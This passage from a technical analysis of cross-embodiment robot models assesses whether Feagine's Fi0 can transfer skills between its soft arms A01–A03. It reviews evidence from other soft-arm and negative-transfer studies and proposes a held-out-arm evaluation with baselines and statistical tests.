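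第一财经 also reports that Dream-1 outputs positions for the grippers but doesn't plan the path of the whole arm, so obstacles, joint limits or a very different arm structure may cause problems. Dream Labs offers to fine-tune the model on a few demonstrations in such cases. The company's claim covers robots with two arms and two-finger grippers, which is a fairly narrow range of bodies, though a wide market.

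OmniAct's result on the short OpenYAM arm remains the best example of zero-shot control on a clearly unusual body. But the training data included a few arms with a reach just as short, so the result is compatible with the claim in *KITE*. It also shows that developers can get around the problem by training on a very wide range of bodies.

### VLAs on a soft arm

The closest published case to moving a skill from a rigid arm to A03 is the work by Su and colleagues on Embuddy. Each of Embuddy's three sections has a rotating joint followed by a soft, tendon-driven part that bends in one plane. Turning the joint changes the direction of the bend. Each section therefore has two adjustable values, as each of A03's segments does, and both arms have six in total, not counting the gripper. The main difference is that, if A03 works like the Hong Kong arm, its cables set the direction of each bend.

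For comparison, the researchers used a rigid UR5 with the same gripper and the same arrangement of cameras. They chose three tasks:

- Put an orange on a plate, with milk, yogurt and a baguette nearby.
- Put either the orange or the milk on the plate, depending on the instruction.
- Pick up a marshmallow and feed it to a person.

Without fine-tuning, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both failed, and Embuddy repeatedly got stuck at its bending limits, which add up to 180 degrees. An upright arm must bend 180 degrees to point its gripper straight down, so an arm with Embuddy's limits could do this only with every section fully bent in the same direction. It could not then move without tilting the gripper. If Embuddy stood upright in the tests, this alone could explain many of the failures, because policies trained on rigid arms often pick things up from above.

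The Hong Kong arm could bend by 261 degrees in total. An A03 with similar limits would have considerably more room to bend than Embuddy did, so it might get stuck less often. But it would still have limits that a rigid arm doesn't, and a policy with no information about them would eventually reach them.

Fine-tuning gave much better results.

| Task | Demonstrations | Result after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
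| Orange | 50 | OpenVLA-OFT did equally well on both arms, and slightly better than π0 on the soft arm |
| Orange or milk | 100 | OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, with no difference between the arms |
| Marshmallow | 20 | Both models worked on the soft arm, OpenVLA-OFT slightly better |

These results are encouraging for so few demonstrations, particularly since feeding a person is one of the tasks best suited to a soft arm. But they come from only ten attempts per task. If two arms each succeed in 7 of 10 attempts, their true success rates could still differ by up to about 40 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that a VLA can learn to use a soft arm, but not that the soft arm is as good as the rigid one.

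Fine-tuning π0 took about 11 hours on one data-centre processor. Fine-tuning OpenVLA-OFT took about 56 hours on an older processor for 150,000 training steps, the number used for the marshmallow task. A laboratory can easily do this once, but a company with many robot arms and tasks would have to keep repeating it.

Two smaller tests suggest that the models were responding to the scene and the instruction rather than only replaying a recorded movement. During the marshmallow task, someone stopped the arm or pushed it away twice, for about five seconds each time, and it returned to its path and finished the task. When the researchers replaced the marshmallows with an orange, the models stopped partway instead of offering it to the person.

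The models always failed when the object was outside the area covered by the demonstrations, even by 10 cm. This matters for Feagine's arms because a longer arm is useful mainly for reaching places a shorter one can't. A policy that had practised a task only within A02's 30 cm reach might work on A03 within that area and fail beyond it. Data from other tasks on A03 could help it there, but Su and colleagues didn't test this. They fine-tuned and tested the models on the same tasks, so their work shows that the models can adapt to a soft arm but doesn't show skill transfer.

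Harder scenes lower the success rate even with far more training data. In ManiSoft, the simulated test from the previous section, OpenVLA-OFT failed most attempts despite training on thousands of scenes. The two experiments use different arms and tasks, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that results with an orange and a plate would hold in cluttered kitchens.

### When other robots' data makes performance worse

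Adding data from other robots can also do harm, which researchers call negative transfer. A simple case occurs when a model can't tell which robot it controls. Suppose two robots need different commands in what looks like the same situation, and training minimises the squared error of a single predicted command. The best prediction is then the average

a = Σᵣ wᵣ aᵣ

where aᵣ is the correct command for robot r and wᵣ is that robot's share of the data. To move its tip 1 cm sideways from a straight position, A01 has to bend by about 0.17 radians and A03 by about 0.04. If 90 per cent of the data comes from A03, the model learns to bend by 0.053 radians. A03's tip then moves 1.3 cm, a third too far, but A01's moves only 3 mm. The robot with the least data suffers most.

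Newer policies such as π0 can represent several possible actions without averaging them into a meaningless command, but they may still choose a command that suits a different robot. Telling the model which robot it controls addresses the cause of both errors. This fits the X-VLA results, where mixed training hurt an early version and learned prompts for each robot were part of the remedy.

Data quality also affects transfer. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (2026) studied walking robots that learned from fixed sets of recordings, with a reward showing how well each movement had worked. When the recordings came from experts, one model trained on all the robots did as well as separate models. When many of the recordings were poor, pooling the robots' data helped the four-legged robots, which supplied the largest share of it. Pooling clearly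 harmed two-legged robots such as the Unitree H1 and G1, which had few similar bodies in the dataset.

This harm came from the combination of poor data and varied bodies. The two-legged robots learned better when trained in isolation on the same kind of data. The harm is therefore most likely for a robot with an unusual body and a small share of a large, mixed-quality dataset. This evidence comes from walking, where a small mistake can make the robot fall, so the effect may be weaker for an arm on a table.

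Human recordings can cause similar problems. *X-Diffusion* (2025) reports that earlier methods for adding human demonstrations sometimes did worse than training on robot data alone. Its own method uses human movements only to the extent that the robot could perform them. This improved results on all five tasks, with larger gains on tasks that had more usable human data. Checking that the target body can perform a movement, as Feagine's conversion software should do, is therefore probably more important than the number of recordings.

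Poor recordings can still be useful for training if they are labelled as poor. Ai, Amin and colleagues trained eight versions of π0.7 on laundry data, using the best 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the recordings or all of them, with and without labels for speed, quality and mistakes. Adding worse recordings kept improving performance when the recordings were labelled, but could lower it when they were not. At run time, the researchers asked the model for the highest quality and no mistakes.

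Feagine's plan has several of the risk factors. Its soft arms would supply a small part of a dataset dominated by people and rigid robots, few of those bodies bend like an A03, and the company wants to include failed attempts. The Embodiment Graph should reduce the confusion between bodies, and labeling the failed attempts could reduce the damage from poor recordings. Feagine could check for harm directly by training a model on the soft arms' data twice, once with the other robots' data and once without it. An overall average could hide a decline on A01 if A03 improved after pooling.

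### From a rigid arm to A03, and from A02 to A03

A model trained only on rigid arms will most likely fail at zero-shot control of A03, except for very simple movements. Both VLAs failed on Embuddy, and even the successful systems of 2026 worked with new rigid arms that could follow much the same gripper paths. Describing A03's bending limits to the model would help only if it had learned from other bodies what such limits mean. A good controller could also reach for an object in open space, since A03's six adjustable numbers are enough to follow many gripper commands.

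Simple pick-and-place will probably work on A03 with 50 to 100 demonstrations of each task, perhaps about as well as on a rigid arm. Embuddy's results support this fairly directly. Tasks that require the arm to bend around an obstacle will probably need more data, because recordings from a rigid arm contain no examples of that motion.

Skill transfer from a rigid arm to A03 is harder to judge. If the training data includes many other tasks on A03, the model could learn how to move the arm from those tasks and how the new task is done from the rigid robot's data. π0.7 succeeded 60 to 80 per cent of the time with new tasks or new combinations of task and robot, but its robots were all rigid. A03 will probably succeed less often, at least at first, and the drop should be largest in tasks that require precise force or a stiff arm.

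Transfer is much more likely to work between A02 and A03. They bend in the same way and probably have similar segments, cables and errors. If Fi0 has been trained on other tasks with both arms, a simple task learned on A02 should usually work on A03 within the space that both can reach. Judging by GET-Zero's results with robot hands, the extra segment will probably reduce performance more than the extra length will, although training on both arms should make that reduction smaller.

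A03 can't always copy A02's gripper positions, even though it is longer and has more freedom. In the earlier S-shape example, A02 held its tip upright 19.1 cm above its base. Suppose A03 has three equal segments that can each bend by up to 90 degrees. If its tip points straight up, the lowest and highest segments each add at least 10.6 cm of height and the middle one can't lower the tip, so the tip is at least 21.2 cm above the base. To grasp the same object from the same direction, A03 would need a lower base. Otherwise, Fi0 would have to choose a different approach.

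Moving a skill from A03 to A02 is likely to be harder. A03 can keep its gripper pointing down while it moves freely above a table. This requires five degrees of freedom, and A02 has only four. If A02 hangs from a support and keeps its gripper vertical, moving the tip 10 cm to the side also raises it by about 2.3 cm, and the height can't be adjusted separately. A02 can lift a cube over the rim of a bowl only by tilting the gripper or moving its base. If a recording from A03 shows neither motion, Fi0 would have to generate it without an example.

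## What has been shown for Fi0, and a test of its claim

These estimates come from tests of other companies' robots, because Feagine has published no measurements of how well Fi0 performs. Most of what it has published describes the design.

| Material | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Launch release | The parts of Fi0, the cube and the bowl, the arms' specifications |
| Technical post | The same design, the research aims, five explanatory figures |
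| Product pages | Weight, interfaces, software and suggested uses of each arm |
| Data and headband pages | How Feagine records and checks human movements |

The only error figures in this material are for the headband's cameras. Besides the errors for the stereo pairs, Feagine reports errors of 0.161 to 0.288 pixels for the six cameras calibrated individually. These are good values, but they don't show whether a robot can learn a task from the recordings.

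The figures in the technical post illustrate ideas, such as one demonstration leading to different actions on different bodies, but Feagine gives no results with them. The product pages describe the arms and their control software, and Feagine recommends A03 to buyers for their own research on "cross-task generalisation".

Feagine Robotics also links to an introduction video and a media kit. Video is weak evidence for a claim like this one. A clip of A01 and A03 doing the same task would show that both arms can do it, but not how many attempts had failed or whether one model had controlled both arms.

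### What was missing at launch

Darth Sahara, who writes for the Russian technology site iXBT, listed the gaps three days after the launch and concluded that Feagine had announced an architecture without proving that it transfers skills. The right-hand column below explains why each gap matters.

| Missing item | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Size and make-up of the training data | Whether a task or an arm in a test was really new to the model |
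| Number of parameters and details of the implementation | Whether Fi0 can run on the robot itself |
| Evaluation method | What counted as a success, and who chose the attempts |
| Success rates for the same tasks on A01, A02 and A03 | Whether skills survive a change of arm |
| Comparison with a separate policy for each arm | Whether one shared model is worth having |
| Delay | How fast an arm can safely move near people |
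| Recovery from errors | Whether a slip ends the task |
| Safety data | How hard the arm hits things, and how often |
| Access for outside developers | Whether anyone else can check the claims |

The last item is slightly odd because Feagine Robotics says Fi0 "gives researchers and developers a single model" for different bodies. Using it would require a download or an online service, and Feagine announced neither.

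As of early December 2026, Feagine still does not seem to have released a paper, code, model weights, benchmark scores, customer results or a successor to Fi0. This doesn't mean that Fi0 fails, since the company may be preparing a paper or keeping its results from competitors. But Skild AI and Generalist AI both published success rates for their one-demonstration models in the same month as Feagine's launch, so a company can publish numbers this early.

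### How the press reported the launch

Most coverage, including NetEase's Chinese report, closely followed the release. The Indonesian site Tirto reprinted it in full, with a disclaimer that a third party had supplied the text. Kowal (2026), in *Chińczycy połączyli człowieka z ośmiornicą*, retold it for Polish readers and cited the release as the only source. Kowal describes what Fi0 "is supposed to" do and points out that the differences between the arms allow a test of whether one model can carry knowledge between them.

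iXBT went furthest beyond the release, although it too worked from published material and credited the website Interesting Engineering as its source. Darth Sahara asked for reproducible tests, an open experimental method and comparisons with other systems. None of these four outlets described a journalist watching Fi0 control an arm.

### Wanxun's NOVA 2.0

Wanxun (万勋科技), a rival Chinese maker of flexible robots, instead emphasized commercial use to show that its model works when it announced NOVA 2.0 in September 2026. According to Leiphone's *从Demo到1000万次真实作业，万勋发布NOVA2.0柔性具身大脑*, Wanxun's robots have carried out more than 10 million operations in over 40 industrial settings, including construction, power supply and manufacturing.

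NOVA 2.0 has two layers. One plans the sequence of steps, and a faster one builds each movement from a library of ready-made actions and adjusts it using touch and other sensing. Wanxun says generating a movement takes 20 milliseconds. An arm tip moving at A03's top speed would travel about 2.3 cm in that time, compared with nearly 18 cm in the 150 milliseconds DreamZero needs. The comparison is rough because DreamZero also predicts video, and Wanxun may not be counting the time its cameras and motors take.

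Wanxun also claims that one model suits single joints, soft arms, pairs of arms, dexterous hands and humanlike robots. Its soft bodies use air pressure instead of tendons. If the claim is right, the range is wider than Feagine's three arms, but Leiphone reports no success rate for any of these bodies and no result for transferring a skill between them.

Some of the other figures are hard to interpret:

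- The article puts "delivery success" above 99.9 per cent, in a list of demanding requirements that the robots had to meet. It could refer to single operations or to whole customer orders.
- The 10 million operations cover all of Wanxun's standard products and appear to include work with earlier versions of the model.
- Wanxun says a new setting needs as little as 1 per cent of the usual starting data. The article doesn't explain what is usual, and the saving applies to new settings and tasks, not new bodies.

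Wanxun also trains some parameters for each new setting, while Feagine wants Fi0 to take up a new task without any training. Leiphone's coverage of Wanxun is promotional and describes no test method. Still, if Wanxun's robots have performed millions of operations for paying customers, that would be good evidence that they are useful and fairly durable, and Feagine has published nothing comparable for Fi0. Both companies still lack an experiment that tests transfer between bodies.

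### Holding out one arm

The A series suits such an experiment well. Feagine Robotics calls the arms a "repeatedly verifiable" set of differences between bodies. The basic method is to train Fi0 on two of the arms and test it on the third. Repeating this with each arm left out in turn would test two kinds of transfer. A02 lies between the other two in length, payload and number of segments, so a model trained on A01 and A03 would only have to interpolate. If A01 or A03 were left out, the model would have to extrapolate beyond the range covered by its training arms.

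A test that leaves out A03 would also have to exclude the arm's dimensions from the converted headband recordings and the simulated data. If either source included them, A03 would not be new to the model, even if no real A03 had supplied a recording.

A second version of the experiment would test skill transfer instead of zero-shot control. The researchers would train the model on the third arm, leaving out only the tasks used in the test. This is closer to what most of Feagine's customers would need, since Feagine can collect data on every arm it sells.

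Tests across different soft arms are feasible. MIT News reported in 2026 on a learned controller for soft arms that can follow a path, place an object or hold the whole arm in a chosen shape. According to Tech Briefs, the researchers tested it on two physical arms, one using cables and the other a shape-memory alloy, a metal that returns to an earlier shape when heated. The work shows that a laboratory can run one system on quite different soft bodies, but it concerns control of the arm and doesn't test whether a model can carry over knowledge of a task.

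### Tasks that all three arms can do

Feagine's example is a poor choice for comparing all three arms. With a fixed base, A01 can lift a cube only by bending, which also tilts the cube. A failure by A01 might show only that the arm was too simple for the task.

Pushing a light block across a table would be fairer. If A01 hangs straight down, it can sweep its tip about 4 cm from side to side at almost the same height. The task could be to push a 50 g block into a marked area 3 cm away, from the left or right depending on the instruction. A02 and A03 can make the same push with different bends. Pressing whichever of two buttons lights up would also be a suitable task.

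The cube and the bowl can still serve as a harder task for A02 and A03. Placing a jug in front of the cube would then show whether Fi0 uses A03's extra segment to go around the jug. Before any of these tests, a person should steer each arm through each task with a joystick. If the person can't complete a task, the task or the height of the base needs to change.

### What to compare Fi0 with

A success rate for Fi0 alone, such as 80 per cent on A03, might mean that the model carries skills over well or that the task is easy. Three comparisons would distinguish between these explanations.

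The most important comparison is with a policy trained only on the new arm. It should have the same size and general training on images and text as Fi0, so that the two differ only in the robot and human data they learned from. If it needs 200 demonstrations to do what Fi0 does with 10, Fi0's additional robot and human data has saved 190 demonstrations.

Comparing Fi0 with another version that receives a robot label in place of the Embodiment Graph, with everything else unchanged, would measure what the description of the body adds. The other version's output could have six places for bend angles, with A01 using two and A02 four. An arm absent from training would have no label of its own, so without new data this version would have to use the label of the most similar arm.

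The last comparison would use a conventional controller on the new arm instead of a learned policy. Software would retarget the tip's path from a successful run on A02 to A03, adjusting for the new positions of the objects. The controller should have the same shape sensors as Fi0; otherwise, Fi0 might do better only because it had better measurements. If the controller does as well as Fi0, the task requires little more than ordinary retargeting.

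Each learned system should also be tested with several amounts of data from the new arm, such as 0, 10, 50 and 200 demonstrations. The following results are invented to show what a fairly good outcome for Feagine might look like with A03 left out.

| Success on A03 with | 0 demonstrations | 10 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fi0 | 60% | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| Fi0 with a robot label | 15% | 40% | 70% | 86% |
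| Policy trained on A03 alone | – | 20% | 55% | 85% |
| Conventional controller | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In this example, Fi0 does better with no demonstrations than the A03 policy does with 50. With 200, the three learned systems are almost equal, so testing only at that amount would not show the benefit.

The table also gives a way to measure Feagine's claim that task knowledge stays "intact". One can divide Fi0's success rate without new data by the rate that a well-trained A03 policy reaches:

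R = 60/85 = 0.71

An R close to 1 would justify the word. Directly comparing Fi0's scores on A03 and A02 would be misleading, because one arm may be better suited to the task.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Robotics papers often report 10 or 20 attempts per task, which leaves a wide range of possible true rates. A standard way to calculate this range is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

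Here n is the number of attempts, p is the share that succeeded, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. If researchers repeated an experiment many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 16 successes in 20 attempts, p is 0.8 and the formula gives

(0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192

or roughly 58 to 92 per cent. A robot at the bottom of that range fails two times in five, while one at the top fails about once in twelve. More attempts narrow the range, but slowly.

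| Successes | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 16 of 20 | 58–92% |
| 40 of 50 | 67–89% |
| 80 of 100 | 71–87% |
| 160 of 200 | 74–85% |

Comparing two systems is harder still, because both success rates are uncertain. Suppose Fi0 succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts and the version with a robot label in 12 of 20. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 30 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference between 80 and 60 per cent, a laboratory needs about 80 attempts with each system. For a difference between 80 and 70 per cent, it needs about 290 with each.

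Using the same starting layouts for both systems makes the attempts more informative. Imagine 100 layouts, with these results:

| | Label version succeeds | Label version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fi0 succeeds | 62 | 18 |
| Fi0 fails | 6 | 14 |

Fi0's success rate is 80 per cent and the other version's is 68. If the attempts are treated as two unrelated sets, a gap of this size would occur by chance about 5 per cent of the time. But both systems had the same outcome on 76 layouts, so those layouts don't help show which is better. On the other 24, Fi0 alone succeeded on 18 and the other version alone on 6. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. Researchers should also alternate between the systems, as Google DeepMind did, and have someone score the videos without knowing which system was in control.

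The full experiment would be manageable. The invented table has 12 combinations of system and amount of data, counting the conventional controller once. At 100 two-minute attempts per combination, one task on one arm would take 40 hours. Two tasks on all three arms would take 240 hours, or six working weeks at one test bench. Training would probably cost more, because Feagine would need versions of Fi0 with and without the Embodiment Graph for each arm left out of training. Smaller versions of the model might be enough to answer the main question.

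The same attempts could fill several other gaps in iXBT's list. Software can record the time from camera image to command, a force sensor under the bowl can measure collisions, and someone can push the arm away partway through to see whether it recovers.

### Testing the demonstration and the body description

Feagine Robotics also claims that Fi0 can learn from one demonstration, and that the same demonstration can serve several kinds of robot. This needs a separate test. A person could record an unfamiliar task once with the headband, and researchers could give that recording to Fi0 on each arm. Repeating the attempts without the recording, and again with a recording of a different task, would show whether Fi0 uses it. Comparing the model's parameter files before and after would show whether any training took place.

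If Feagine gave outsiders access to the finished model, they could test whether Fi0 uses the Embodiment Graph without needing a specially trained version. They could run A03 with the correct graph, then with one that gives a wrong length for a segment. They would have to do this at low speed or in a simulator, since the arm may go to the wrong place. If the error made no difference, Fi0 would probably be working out the arm's length from images or ignoring it. A clear drop in performance would show that the model uses the graph, but not that it could handle a new arm.

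### Results for and against the claim

The best result for Feagine would be an R close to 1 on all three arms, with Fi0 clearly ahead of both the robot label and the conventional controller. An R of 0.7 with a large reduction in demonstrations would still be commercially valuable, but "intact" would be too strong a word for that result.

If the robot label does just as well, the Embodiment Graph adds little, even if pooling data from several arms helps. If the conventional controller matches Fi0, Feagine could transfer these tasks by converting tip paths, without a model that takes account of the body. A match is quite possible for pushing a block in open space and less likely for reaching around a jug. The most damaging result would be an A03 policy that overtakes Fi0 after only 10 demonstrations, because training a new policy for each arm would then be easier.

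The outcome may well differ from arm to arm. Fi0 could do well on A02, which lies between the other two, and poorly on A01 and A03. Fi0 would then be useful for adding arms of intermediate size, but the result would give little support to Feagine's claim that Fi0's reach "extends to a wider range of robot structures".
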